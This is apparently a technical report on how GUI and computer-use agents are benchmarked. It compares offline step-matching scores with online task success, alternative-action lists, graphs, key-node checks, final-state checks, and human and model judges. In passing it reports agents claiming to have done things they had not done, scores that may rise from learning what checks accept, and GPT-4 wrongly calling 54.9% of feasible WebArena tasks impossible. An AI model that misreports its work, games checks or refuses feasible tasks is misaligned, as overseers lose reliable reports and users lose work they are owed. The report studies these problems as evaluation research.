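A linear fit to the offline scores accounts for about 79% of the variation in task success when the correlation is 0.89, and 40% when it is 0.63. Without the penalty, the reward on the training steps kept rising while the models got worse on both AndroidControl and AndroidWorld. How well a model matches the recordings it trains on is a poorer guide to task success than how well it matches recordings it hasn't seen.

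It is less clear that the penalty made the offline scores more predictive. The published p-values imply about 14 checkpoints in each group, and with groups that small, a standard test of the difference between correlations of 0.89 and 0.63 gives a p-value of about 0.11. Successive checkpoints from one training run also resemble each other, so they provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. Pooling two model sizes can also raise a correlation by itself if the larger model is better at everything.

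A further experiment fits the theory fairly well. Yang and colleagues trained models only to find a named element on a screen, a one-step task that usually has one right answer. Scores on two tests of this skill correlated at about 0.98 across checkpoints, even without the penalty. Both tests were offline, so this shows that scores can be consistent when there are no alternative actions or later steps, but not that they predict task success.

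The evidence from Android in the Wild is older and more limited. When Rawles and colleagues had people check one agent's runs on four test sets, the step match rate tended to be higher on the sets where people judged more runs successful. They consider the match rate most reliable for short tasks. One reason is that, in the formula, the possible damage from each percentage point of invalid actions grows with $H$.

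However, with only four pairs of scores, a correlation has to exceed 0.95 to pass the usual 5% significance test. All four pairs also come from the same agent, so they show that harder test sets lowered both scores, but they can't show whether an agent that matches more steps than another is also the better agent.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *OPENCUA*, compared different agents. They introduced AgentNetBench, the offline desktop benchmark, which accepts several actions at many steps. They report that its scores follow a power law with task success on OSWorld-Verified, a set of desktop tasks that agents carry out in working software. A power law has the form

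$$J \approx a M^{b}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants. One would expect something like this if agents had to get about $b$ steps right in a row, with the same chance at each. Wang and colleagues limited the online runs to 15 steps, because agents with more steps have more chances to recover from mistakes that the offline test counts against them.

Their results tables include both scores for five agents:

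| Agent | AgentNetBench steps matched | OSWorld-Verified tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 64.8% | 3.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 67.0% | 4.4% |
| OpenAI CUA | 73.1% | 26.0% |
| OpenCUA-7B | 75.2% | 24.3% |
| OpenCUA-32B | 79.1% | 29.7% |

The correlation across these five is about 0.96, but most of it comes from the gap between the two general-purpose Qwen models and the three agents built to operate computers. Task success rises by 21.6 points as the share of matched steps goes from 67.0% to 73.1%, but by only 3.7 points as it goes from 73.1% to 79.1%. AgentNetBench separates agents that can hardly use a computer from agents that can, but it is much less informative about how the stronger agents rank.

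### The same score with different success rates

Four agents in the GUI-Libra paper matched almost exactly the same share of AndroidControl steps. Two of them are OpenAI models paired with UGround, a model that turns a description of a target into a point on the screen.

| Agent | AndroidControl steps matched | AndroidWorld tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| GUI-Libra-3B | 57.3% | 25.2% (29 of 115) |
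| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 56.5% | 32.2% (37) |
| GPT-4.1 with UGround | 57.5% | 37.4% (43) |
| GPT-4o with UGround | 57.0% | 42.6% (49) |

GPT-4o completed 20 more tasks than GUI-Libra-3B, a difference too large to put down to chance. But GUI-Libra-3B's offline score was higher by a fraction of a point. Its lead was larger on the paper's version of Mind2Web, where it matched 42.7% of steps and GPT-4o matched 36.2%.

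The paper's strongest model shows a similar reversal against GPT-5:

| Test | Measure | GUI-Libra-8B | GPT-5 with UGround |
|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidControl | Steps matched | **64.3%** | 61.3% |
| Mind2Web | Steps matched | **50.5%** | 47.0% |
| AndroidWorld | Tasks completed | 42.6% | **48.7%** |
| Online-Mind2Web | Tasks completed | 28.0% | **29.7%** |

GUI-Libra-8B scores higher than GPT-5 on both matching tests but lower on both online ones. Two of these gaps could be chance. The AndroidControl test has only 398 steps, so GUI-Libra-8B's three-point lead is about 12 steps, and GPT-5's lead on AndroidWorld is seven tasks out of 115. GUI-Libra-8B's lead on Mind2Web is more reliable because that test has 3,349 steps.

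On Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on live websites, which model scores higher depends on the language model that judges the runs. GPT-5 scores 26.0% to GUI-Libra-8B's 19.3% when OpenAI's o4-mini is the judge, but 33.3% to 36.7% when WebJudge-7B is. The table reports the average of the two judges' scores. GPT-5's 1.7-point lead in that average is weak evidence that it is better at these tasks, because the two judges rank the models in opposite orders.

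There are also several differences between the agents and between the tests:

- GUI-Libra's training data comes partly from AndroidControl and a version of Mind2Web, the same collections behind both matching tests. Yang and colleagues did not train GPT-5 on them.
- They used Qwen3-VL-32B to clean the AndroidControl test, which cut it from 500 steps to 398, and to rewrite the action histories in the Mind2Web test. GUI-Libra-8B is built on a smaller model from the same family, so the cleaning may have favoured steps that this family finds easy.
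- GPT-5 depends on UGround to locate its targets, so some of its misses may be UGround's.
- The online tests use different tasks from the offline ones.

A better comparison would run each agent offline and online on the same apps. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) built both kinds of test for popular Chinese phone apps in *UItron*. Their offline test draws on more than a million recorded steps from 100 apps, and their online test runs on real phones that agents control remotely. Even with tests like these, online success rates would probably exceed the offline complete match rate, as they did in the SeeAct tests. The size of the gap would also depend on the models used as judges, since Zeng and colleagues average several models' scores for each run.

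### What an agent gains from learning the dataset

Agents trained on the same kind of recordings as the test have an advantage in matching scores that doesn't always carry over to live tasks. The clearest case is FLAN-T5-XL, which was trained on Mind2Web. Of the three agents that chose their own targets, it had the highest step match rate but the lowest success rate on live tasks.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge a similar advantage for their own models. They attribute the relatively high AgentNetBench scores of OpenCUA-7B and OpenCUA-32B to training on the same kind of tasks and the same set of actions as the benchmark. The training data also went through the same processing, which merges consecutive key presses into one typing action and a run of scrolls into one scroll. The OpenCUA models could learn from thousands of examples what counts as a single step in this dataset, while OpenAI's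 agent wasn't trained on this convention.

This may explain why OpenCUA-7B beats OpenAI CUA offline, 75.2% to 73.1%, but trails it online, 24.3% to 26.0% with 15 steps allowed. That online gap is too small to mean much, because OpenCUA-7B's three runs ranged from 23.1% to 26.2%. With 50 steps, OpenAI CUA leads 31.3% to 28.1%, and no OpenCUA-7B run reached 29%.

The average over steps also hides a weakness that matters in live runs, where the agent has to know when to stop. OpenCUA-7B ended the task at the right step only 44.3% of the time, compared with 80.0% for OpenAI's agent. This difference has little effect on the average because ending the task accounts for only about 8% of the actions in AgentNetBench.

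Some gains from similar training data reflect more than habits picked up from the dataset. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on Windows and macOS recordings did better on AgentNetBench, which covers those systems, while models trained on Ubuntu recordings did better on OSWorld, which mostly covers Ubuntu. The Windows and macOS models also did better on WindowsAgentArena, where agents carry out tasks in working Windows software, so they had learned something useful about those programs. A matching score can't separate that knowledge from familiarity with the recording format.

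GUI-Libra's training also improved task success. The three-billion-parameter model went from matching 36.4% of AndroidControl steps to 57.3%, and from completing 3.5% of AndroidWorld tasks to 25.2%. Yet agents without that training completed more tasks at the same match rate. Part of the rise in the model's match rate probably came from learning to make the annotators' choices, though GPT-4o may also be better at handling situations that no recording covers.

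Yang and colleagues also tested what happens when their models stop writing out their reasoning before each action. These results are for the three-billion-parameter model, either after supervised training alone or after the full training, which adds reinforcement learning:

| Version | Mind2Web steps | AndroidControl steps | AndroidWorld tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training, reasoning on | 32.0% | 44.5% | 13.0% |
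| The same model, reasoning off | 37.1% | 42.7% | 8.7% |
| Full training, with reasoning | 42.7% | 55.8% | 25.2% |
| Full training, without reasoning | 43.4% | 48.7% | 12.2% |

Switching off the first model's reasoning raised its Mind2Web score by 5.1 points, but the model completed five fewer tasks on AndroidWorld. Training the second model without any reasoning raised its Mind2Web score slightly but cut the number of AndroidWorld tasks it completed from 29 to 14. A developer who looked only at Mind2Web scores would have removed the reasoning in both cases.

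Scores on AndroidControl, which uses phone apps as AndroidWorld does, moved in the right direction in both cases. But the first drop was only 1.8 points, or about seven steps, which would have worried few developers. The fully trained model's AndroidControl score is also 1.5 points lower here than in the paper's main results.

### Which comparisons a matching score can support

For two agents, A and B, the difference in how often they take valid actions is

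$$(M_A - M_B) + (\eta_A - \eta_B)$$

An agent with a higher step match rate therefore takes more valid actions only if the other agent doesn't make up the difference with valid actions that the benchmark counts as misses. For example, GUI-Libra-8B missed 35.7% of AndroidControl steps and GPT-5 missed 38.7%. If 35% of GUI-Libra-8B's misses and 40% of GPT-5's were valid alternatives, both agents would take a valid action on about 76.8% of steps. The 35% and 40% are invented, but a difference of that size seems quite likely when one agent has trained on the annotators' choices and the other hasn't.

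On a 398-step test, GUI-Libra-8B has about 142 misses and GPT-5 about 154, so a reviewer could settle this question by checking every miss by hand. This would give an estimate of $\eta$ for each agent, but it wouldn't show how either handles the situations its own actions create.

Matching scores are most reliable for comparing versions of one system that share a platform, an action format and similar training. The four GUI-Libra models rank in the same order on AndroidControl and AndroidWorld, apart from a tie between the top two. Their ranking on Mind2Web also matches their ranking by average score on Online-Mind2Web. The models differ in size and starting point, but they were trained on the same recordings, so they probably behave similarly in many ways.

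Large differences in matching scores are also informative. An agent that matches 25% of steps is unlikely to be as good as one that matches 60%, unless it uses a different action format or takes very different routes. Matching scores are a reasonable way to compare general-purpose models with trained computer-use agents, which score far apart on AgentNetBench, and to test whether a new model can do the tasks at all.

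A lead of a few points is weak evidence when only one agent has trained on the benchmark's recordings. The same is true when only one writes out its reasoning, uses a separate model to find its targets, or was tested on a different platform from the one where it will work. In those cases, the agents may differ as much in $\eta$ and $C$ as in $M$.

No matching score in these studies can be converted directly into a success rate. A developer could run a few versions of a system online, fit a curve relating their matching scores to their success rates, and use it to estimate the next version's success rate. The estimate would be reliable only if the new version chose among valid actions much as the earlier ones did. Yang and colleagues' experiments suggest that an ordinary change, such as switching off the written reasoning, can make the estimate unreliable.

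## Accepting several paths or only the key steps

A step match rate would be easier to interpret if it also counted valid actions that the recorded person didn't take. Several benchmarks try to do this. They still start from human demonstrations but accept more than one action at a step, merge several recordings, ignore extra actions, or check only the points that every route should pass through.

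### Several accepted actions at one step

To build AgentNetBench, the offline desktop test, Wang and colleagues reviewed 100 recorded tasks by hand, removed redundant actions and listed several acceptable actions for each step. A click is correct if it lands in the box around an accepted target. The software compares typed text by edit distance, the number of characters to insert, delete or change to make two texts match. Keyboard shortcuts must match exactly, and the agent must declare the task finished at exactly the labelled step.

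Labeling extra actions as correct can help only so much, because the test still replays the recorded screens. In live runs, when the task was to reopen the last closed browser tab, Wang and colleagues' agent sometimes pressed Ctrl+Shift+T and sometimes went through the history menu, which takes many steps. Suppose a recording used the menu and a reviewer added the shortcut as an accepted first action. An agent that presses the shortcut gets credit for that step, but the next recorded screen shows the open menu instead of the restored tab. To score on the remaining steps, the agent has to do the task again through the menu.

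The number of alternatives in AgentNetBench is also unclear. The published statistics list 2,143 actions for 100 tasks that average 17.63 steps. If that total includes alternatives, the benchmark accepts about 1.2 actions per step, but the breakdown by action type adds up to only 1,271.

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026) did the same for phones in *SecAgent* with CMGUI-Bench, which has 390 tasks and 2,574 steps in 44 Chinese apps. They rechecked every step for other reasonable actions. For example, a user can often submit a search by tapping either the search button or a suggestion, and can reach some pages by tapping a tag or swiping.

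Extra labels don't remove differences in convention. Four of the seven-billion-parameter models in Xie, Chen and colleagues' tests matched between 64% and 84% of all steps but only 3% to 6% of swipes. The swipe rates may be that low because "swipe up" refers to the finger's movement in the models' output and the page's movement in the benchmark, or the reverse.

Wu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *LiteGUI*, use lists of accepted actions to train agents instead of to score a benchmark. For each recorded situation $s$, people check a list $\mathcal{B}(s)$ of valid actions. The agent's action $\hat a$ earns its best score against anything on the list:

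$$R(s, \hat a) = \max_{a \in \mathcal{B}(s)} \phi(\hat a, a)$$

Here $\phi$ gives partial credit for the right action type, position and text. Wu, Cai and colleagues call the list a finite approximation of the valid actions, so a low score still doesn't prove that the agent made a mistake.

### Merging recordings into a graph

In *ElderBench*, Zhan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested phone agents on 249 requests collected from 28 older adults. They judged 119 of the tasks unsuitable for live testing because these involved payments, private accounts or content that changes too quickly. For these tasks, annotators recorded several valid demonstrations on real phones. Software then compared the text, components and source app of the screens across recordings, and merged those it classified as equivalent. Each merged screen is a node in a graph, and each recorded action is an arrow to the next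 node.

The agent starts at the first node and follows the arrow that matches its action, so it continues from the result of its own choice, which AgentNetBench doesn't allow. A tap can miss by up to 50 pixels, and text needs only an approximate match. The run succeeds if the agent reaches an end node and declares the task finished.

Merging can also create routes that nobody recorded in full. Suppose one person enters a flight search by hand and sorts the results, while another opens a saved search and filters them. If both pass through the same results screen, the graph also accepts entering the search by hand and then filtering, or opening the saved search and then sorting.

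The same feature can give false credit. Suppose the user wants a nonstop flight, and the software merges two results screens that look alike, even though only one has the nonstop filter on. An agent could then skip the filter and still reach the end node. The opposite error is probably more common. An action that would work on the phone gets no credit if no annotator took it from that screen.

### Why nobody can record every route

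Suppose a travel site has three filters, for nonstop flights, morning departures and free baggage. The user can tick them in any order, and two different buttons open the filter panel. That already gives

$$2 \times 3! = 12$$

correct routes. With $n$ filters and $m$ other choices between two equivalent actions, there are $n! \times 2^m$ routes. Four filters and three such choices give 192.

A graph is more compact, because the screen depends on which filters are ticked, not the order in which they were ticked. Five filters can be ticked in 120 orders but produce only $2^5 = 32$ combinations. Somebody still has to record the arrows between the screens. Thirty arrows lead from a screen with two filters ticked to one with three, and each direct route uses only one of them, so the full graph needs at least 30 recordings.

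In practice, some routes are also much rarer than others. If 5% of people take a route, the chance that ten independent recordings all miss it is

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

A benchmark would need 59 recordings to have a 95% chance of including a route that 5% of people take. Even if people used all 12 routes in the first example equally often, ten recordings would miss about five of them on average, since $12 \times (11/12)^{10} \approx 5.0$.

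Collecting more human recordings will not capture routes that only an agent would take, such as reading every fare from the page's code and skipping the sorting step. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their annotators may not know the most efficient methods, such as keyboard shortcuts or scripts. A reviewer can add such actions by hand, but only if they think of them.

### Measuring overlap with one recording

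Another fix keeps a single recording but doesn't require the agent to follow it step by step. In *Understanding the Weakness of Large Language Model Agents*, Xing, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced AndroidArena, a benchmark that runs agents in a working Android system. They asked annotators to record the shortest route available, which should exclude many optional steps.

After a run, the software finds the longest common subsequence of the agent's actions and the recorded ones. This is the longest series of actions that both contain in the same order, with any number of other actions in between.

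The flight recording from the start of this report can be written as W B C D S P F, for choosing "One way", entering Boston, entering Chicago, picking 12 June, pressing Search, sorting by price and opening the cheapest flight. Suppose two agents attempt the task. The first opens the "Multi-city" tab by mistake (M), corrects this, enters Chicago before Boston and finds the cheapest flight without sorting. The second copies the recording but picks 13 June (E).

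| Run | Actions | Longest common subsequence | Share of the recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right flight | M W C B D S F | W C D S F | 5/7 = 71% |
| Wrong date | W B C E S P F | W B C S P F | 6/7 = 86% |

The first agent loses no credit for its opening mistake, which is the purpose of the method. But it loses credit for two actions, one because of the order of the cities and one because it didn't sort, so it scores lower than the agent that chose the wrong day.

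Xing and colleagues don't report this share directly. One of their two main scores, the task completion ratio, is $k/L$, where $k$ is the last matched action's position in the recording and $L$ is the recording's length. Both flight runs score $7/7 = 1$. The paper's own example has the same problem when it compares the recording ABCDEFG with the run AXYBUVWEFFFGZ. Their common subsequence is ABEFG, so the completion ratio is again 1, although the agent never took actions C and D.

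The other score, called task reward, gives more weight to matches near the end. A match at position $i$ is worth $\gamma^{L-i}$, where $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. The first flight agent loses $\gamma$ for not sorting, plus a smaller amount for the order of the cities. The second loses only $\gamma^3$ for choosing the wrong date, so it gets the higher reward for any $\gamma$ above zero.

Extra actions don't reduce the overlap even when they do harm. An agent could buy the wrong ticket, go back, follow the recorded route and still match all seven actions. AndroidArena reports a separate efficiency score that falls as runs get longer, but the unwanted purchase would lower it no more than the same number of harmless extra steps.

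### Checking only the required points

*WebCanvas* (Pan, Kong and colleagues, 2024) marks key nodes, the steps that any successful route has to include, instead of listing every route. One of its tasks is to find top-rated upcoming adventure films on the review site Rotten Tomatoes. A user can start from the site's home page or a search engine, and can choose the genre before or after sorting. The key nodes are reaching the right page, applying the genre filter and sorting by popularity. In the travel example, three checks, one for each filter, would replace the list of 12 routes.

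Pan and colleagues run agents on live websites, and a program checks whether the agent reaches each key node. They prefer to identify a node by the page's address, because a change in layout is less likely to alter the address than a button's position in the code. When the address isn't enough, the program checks which element the agent used or what value it entered. Depending on the node, the program requires an exact match, looks for a given phrase, or uses a language model to compare meanings. The completion rate is the share of key nodes reached, and a task counts as a success only if the agent reaches all of them.

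The resulting dataset, Mind2Web-Live, has 542 tasks adapted from Mind2Web. They average 8.4 recorded steps and 4.5 key nodes, so a little under half the steps have no direct check. Some of these are optional, and later checks cover others indirectly.

Deciding which steps a task requires was difficult. Of 780 tasks selected from Mind2Web, 96 no longer worked on the live sites. Pan and colleagues dropped another 142, or 21% of the remainder, because the task was ambiguous or its key nodes were hard to define. The tasks they kept may therefore be more clear-cut than ordinary requests.

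Annotators can also mark a step as required when it isn't. An agent that compares the films' popularity itself, without using the site's sort control, could give the right answer and still miss a key node. Checking too few steps is also a risk. The last key node alone was enough to establish success in only 46 of the 104 test tasks. Pan and colleagues conclude that a benchmark on live sites needs intermediate checks, but their count doesn't show that checking all of a task's key nodes is enough.

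The simplest version of this approach checks only whether the agent reaches a single page. Wu and colleagues, for example, count how often BacktrackAgent reaches the last page of the recorded path. This check misses some of what the agent does on a page. *ReachAgent* (2025) describes an earlier phone agent that learns two kinds of subtask, reaching a page and performing an operation on it. The final-page check mainly tests the first. An agent ordering coffee could choose the wrong cup size and still pass if the benchmark treats the checkout pages for both sizes as the same.

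### How much the scores changed

The best way to test these repairs would be to score the same runs with and without the alternatives, then compare both scores with human judgements. None of the results in these papers does all of this.

The page-based check comes closest. In Wu and colleagues' Mobile3M tests, the trained agents' success rates were 15 to 21 percentage points higher under this check than under full-path matching. Without human verdicts, it is unclear how many of the additional successes were real.

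The main results for AgentNetBench and CMGUI-Bench give only one step score per model, with the alternative actions counted as correct, so they don't show how much the extra labels raised scores. Qwen3-VL-8B's 91.1% on CMGUI-Bench, for example, could be due to easy tasks as much as to lenient labels.

ElderBench's scores are just as hard to interpret. Qwen3-VL-Plus completed 76.15% of the live tasks but only 15.97% of the offline tasks, which are scored with graphs. Zhan and colleagues suggest that the graph rule may partly explain the lower offline scores, but note that the two sets use different tasks and apps. They also report 93.08% agreement between human judgement and the language model that judged the live runs, but this figure does not cover the graphs.

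For AndroidArena, Xing and colleagues compared their scores with GPT-4's judgments of whether each task was done. The correlation was 0.91 for the completion ratio and 0.87 for the task reward. The automatic measures therefore broadly agree with one another, but the comparison included no human judgments. GPT-4's results as an agent on single-app tasks suggest that some valid routes still went uncredited. It judged 75.9% of its runs successful, while their average completion ratio was 68.9%. If every successful run had included the last recorded action, the average ratio would have been at least 75.9%. Either some runs succeeded by another route, or GPT-4 counted some failures as successes.

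Pan and colleagues tested three models on the same 40 tasks, first by comparing the models' actions with recorded ones and then by checking whether the models reached key nodes on live sites. One of the models, MindAct, had been trained on Mind2Web's recordings.

| Model | Steps matched offline | Complete match offline | Key nodes reached live | All key nodes reached live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MindAct | 44.3% | 10.0% | 25.5% | 7.5% |
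| GPT-4 | 28.4% | 5.0% | 41.1% | 10.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 15.5% | 2.5% | 35.4% | 10.0% |

MindAct ranks first offline and last online. The last column differs by only one task, three against four, but the gap in key nodes reached is much larger. This comparison changes more than the scoring, because the agents also moved from stored pages to live websites that had changed since MindAct's training. Live testing can raise progress scores by itself. *AndroidLens* (2025), which measures progress through nested sub-targets, reports substantially more progress in live runs than on stored screens and attributes this to agents' ability to retry and correct mistakes.

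The clearest measured effect of adding alternatives comes from training. After the first stage of LiteGUI's training, a two-billion-parameter model completed 11.56% of the live desktop tasks in OSWorld. Wu, Cai and colleagues then applied reinforcement learning, either with one accepted action per step or with the full lists. These are averages over five runs:

| Training | OSWorld tasks completed | Lite-Bench tasks completed |
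|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 11.56% | 55.88% |
| Then rewarded for one accepted action | 6.56% | 52.94% |
| Then rewarded for any listed action | 11.84% | 60.58% |

Both tests use live tasks, so more lenient marking of individual steps can't explain the difference. On OSWorld, the lists barely improved on the first stage and mainly avoided the damage done by rewarding a single answer. On Lite-Bench, a set of 160 tasks that Wu, Cai and colleagues built, the lists also improved on the first stage by nearly five points.

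## Scoring the result instead of the path

Lists of accepted actions, merged recordings and key nodes all depend on somebody foreseeing how an agent might do a task. A final-state check requires much less foresight. It is a program that inspects the resulting files, databases, settings or answer after the agent stops. An agent that books the right flight passes whether it sorted the results, filtered them or read every price.

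*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) has 812 tasks of this kind, set on working copies of an online shop, a forum, a code-hosting site and a shop's administration pages. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) has 369 such tasks in desktop software.

### Reset, act, inspect

An evaluation of this kind has four stages:

1. Software puts the environment into a fixed starting state. WebArena has scripts that reset its websites. OSWorld runs each task on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that software can save and restore in full, and then downloads the task's files and opens the right programs.
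2. The agent works until it declares that it has finished or runs out of steps.
3. A program collects the evidence, such as a saved file, a database row or the text in a window. OSWorld calls this program a getter.
4. A second program, the evaluator, compares the evidence with what the task requires.

One WebArena task is to post a question on the forum asking whether the user needs a car in New York. In plain pseudocode, the evaluation runs like this:

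```
restore the forum to its starting state
let the agent act until it stops or reaches the step limit

address = web address of the newest post
text    = text on that post's page

if address contains "/f/nyc" and text contains "a car in NYC":
    pass
else:
    fail
```

The agent can reach the posting form by any route and fill in the fields in any order. It can also open the wrong section first and go back, which would have lowered its score in a comparison with a recording.

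One OSWorld task involves deleting the cookies that Amazon has stored in the browser. An agent could do this through the browser's settings menu or with a terminal command. The getter then copies the cookie data out of the virtual machine, and the evaluator checks it for Amazon cookies. AndroidWorld applies the same approach to phones. If the task is to save a new contact, a check can look for the name and number in the phone's contacts database, whether the agent typed them into the contacts app or added them from the call history.

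Many WebArena tasks require the agent to answer a question instead of changing a website. The software compares the agent's answer with an annotator's by requiring identical text, requiring the answer to contain certain text, or using a language model to judge whether the two answers mean the same thing. The last method lets "2 hour 58 minutes" match "2h58min". *WebChoreArena* (2025), a later set of more tedious web tasks, uses the same three methods.

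### One person's solution inside the check

It is easy to find posts that the forum check would get wrong. "Do I need a car in New York City?" fails because it doesn't contain the phrase "a car in NYC". "Nobody should own a car in NYC" passes, although it isn't a question.

The person who writes each check usually has a particular solution in mind. Zhou and colleagues had annotators carry out each task in full and examine the states along the way. This is a sensible way to catch mistakes, but it doesn't reveal wordings or results the annotator never thought of.

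The most obvious problem is that checks for exact text can reject correct answers. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025) gives the example of a WebArena question that asked for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent replied with a full sentence ending in "Acadia National Park" and failed because the check accepted only those three words. Checks on web addresses can have the same problem. One WebArena check requires an exact address for a list of code changes awaiting review. Taken literally, it would reject an agent that opened the same list with a sorting option added to the end of the address.

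A reference file can be just as narrow as a recorded action sequence. Suppose a user wants monthly totals added to a spreadsheet. The annotator puts them in column D and saves the file as the answer. If the evaluator compares the two files cell by cell, an agent that puts the same totals in column E fails.

A benchmark can also replay an annotator's actions on a fresh copy of a database and require the agent's database to end up the same. The score then still depends on some of the annotator's arbitrary choices. Suppose two flights tie for the lowest price at $180 and the annotator happened to book the earlier one. An agent that books the later one leaves a different row in the database and fails.

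Even then, a final-state check usually fails fewer correct runs than step matching does. The faultless agent in the earlier six-step example had three free choices and matched the whole recording 12.5% of the time. None of those choices changes the booking, so an ordinary final-state check would pass every run. If two flights tied and the check accepted only one, it would pass half of the runs.

Final-state checks can also give credit too easily. OSWorld includes 30 impossible tasks, and an agent gets full marks on them for declaring that the task can't be done. An agent that declared every task impossible without touching the mouse would score

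$$\frac{30}{369} \approx 8.1\%$$

This is higher than the scores of 21 of the 26 model and input combinations that Xie and colleagues originally tested. The best of the 26 scored 12.24%. WebArena also has impossible tasks, and when GPT-4 was instructed to stop if it judged a task impossible, it wrongly called 54.9% of the feasible tasks impossible. Reporting scores for possible and impossible tasks separately, as the WebArena paper does, makes it easy to spot an agent that calls too many tasks impossible.

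### How often the checks are wrong

Lù and colleagues measured how often the check wrongly passed or failed a run. Six experts reviewed 1,302 runs by four agents on five web benchmarks, including WebArena, and decided whether each run had achieved the user's goal. The comparison uses precision, the share of runs passed by the check that the experts considered successful, and recall, the share of runs the experts considered successful that the check passed.

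The benchmarks' official checks had a precision of 83.8% and a recall of 55.9%. They rejected 44% of the successful runs, and about one in six of the runs they passed had actually failed.

The two measures together determine how far a benchmark's success rate is from the experts'. If $P$ is precision and $R$ is recall, then

$$\frac{\text{measured success rate}}{\text{success rate according to experts}} = \frac{R}{P}$$

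For the official checks, this is $55.9/83.8 \approx 0.67$. They reported about two-thirds of the success that the experts saw.

The underreporting would matter less if it affected every agent equally, but it doesn't. These are the WebArena success rates according to the experts, the official checks and a language model acting as a judge:

| Agent | Experts | Official checks | GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
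| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 30.8% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 25.6% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 29.5% | 52.6% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 18.4% | 27.6% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet loses 24 points under the official checks, while Qwen2.5-VL loses only 4. This may be because some models answer in full sentences more often than others. If so, the way a model phrases its answers affects these scores, much as its clicking habits affect a step match rate.

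The experts rank GPT-4o above Qwen2.5-VL, while both automatic methods reverse the order. The percentages appear to come from about 78 runs per agent, so the reversal under the official checks would rest on three runs. The experts can also be wrong. A second annotator who reviewed GPT-4o's WebArena runs agreed with the first on success 89.3% of the time.

Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, looked only at runs that benchmarks had marked as failures. Two language models reviewed all 150, and two groups of people independently reviewed 104 of them, including every case on which the models disagreed. The final verdicts were:

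| Benchmark | Failures reviewed | Correct solution rejected | Broken task |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified | 57 | 8 | 2 |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena (web tasks that involve images) | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| WorkArena (office tasks on a business platform) | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| AssistantBench (questions about the open web) | 23 | 0 | 5 |
| **All** | **150** | **16** | **7** |

Overall, 15.3% of the failure verdicts were wrong, with a 95% confidence interval of 10.4% to 22.0%. The samples for single benchmarks are too small to rank them, but WorkArena's clean result is interesting because its checks look up specific records and fields, which probably leave less room for interpretation than a sentence does. The estimate also depends on who judges. On the 104 runs that everyone reviewed, which deliberately include the hard cases, the share of failure verdicts considered wrong ranged from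 7.7% for one language model to 20.2% for one human group.

OSWorld-Verified is a revised edition of OSWorld, meant to repair faulty tasks and checks. For the original, different people had reviewed each check three times, and Xie and colleagues had spent over 400 hours fixing problems found while people and agents attempted the tasks. Dong and colleagues still found eight correct solutions that the revised edition rejected, as well as a task that asked for the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery data.

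A small rate of faulty checks becomes more important as agents improve. Suppose an agent completes a share $s$ of tasks, and the checks wrongly reject a share $e$ of correct solutions and never pass a failure. Then

$$\text{share of recorded failures that are wrong} = \frac{se}{1 - s + se}$$

With $e = 5\%$, about 2% of recorded failures are actually successes for an agent that completes 30% of tasks, compared with 31% for an agent that completes 90%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, which is high enough for these errors to matter. A further gain of two or three points might come from better computer use or from learning which of several correct results the checks accept.

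The audit doesn't measure wrong passes, because Dong and colleagues didn't review any runs marked as successes. In preliminary tests for *Environment Maps* (2026), a study of agents that use structured notes about a website, WebArena-style checks passed some runs despite badly formatted or invented answers. It instead used WebArena Verified, a revised evaluation that examines the recorded traffic between the browser and the website. The study doesn't count the wrong passes, but the experts in AgentRewardBench disagreed with about one in five passes on WebArena.

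### People as judges on live websites

Final-state checks usually need an environment that the researchers control. On live websites, a person can review the screenshots instead and decide whether the agent did what the user asked.

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, used human annotators to evaluate six agents on Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on 136 live websites. At least two people judged each run, and a third settled disagreements.

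OpenAI and the developers of the agent Browser Use had both reported success rates close to 90% on WebVoyager, an earlier benchmark of live websites. On Online-Mind2Web, OpenAI's Operator completed 61.3% of tasks and Browser Use completed 30.0%. Claude Computer Use 3.7 completed 56.3%, and the other three agents scored between 28.0% and 30.7%. One of those three, SeeAct, had completed 34 of 90 live tasks in its own developers' test a year earlier.

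Errors by the earlier judges explain only part of the drop from about 90%, because WebVoyager's tasks are also easier. Xue and colleagues built a simple agent that searched Google, opened a result and looked for the answer there. It solved 51% of a sample of 100 WebVoyager tasks and 22% of a similar sample from Online-Mind2Web. In the main test, they also started each agent on the relevant website and told it not to use Google Search.

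Some of the gap comes from the judging. WebVoyager's judge is a language model that reads the agent's final message as well as the screenshots, and agents sometimes claim to have done things they haven't. On the Online-Mind2Web runs, this judge agreed with people only 73.9% of the time using GPT-4o and 78.7% using o4-mini.

### Judging with a language model

Human review of 300 runs for every new version of an agent is slow and expensive. Xue and colleagues therefore developed WebJudge, which judges a run in three steps. First, a language model reads the task and lists the requirements a successful run must meet. It then describes each screenshot, rates its relevance from 1 to 5 and keeps the screenshots that score above a threshold. Finally, it uses the task, the list, the selected screenshots and the agent's actions to decide whether the run succeeded.

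The judge receives only selected screenshots because Operator's runs often exceeded 100 screenshots, more than the model can use well at once. A judge that receives only the last screenshot avoids this problem but may miss a filter the agent set much earlier.

With o4-mini, WebJudge agreed with people on 85.7% of runs on average, and the success rates it gave agents differed from theirs by an average of 3.8 points. High agreement is easier to reach when most runs fail. People judged only 28.0% of the runs by one agent, Agent-E, to be successful, so a judge that marked every run a failure would have agreed with them 72% of the time. WebJudge agreed with them 86.3% of the time, about 14 points more.

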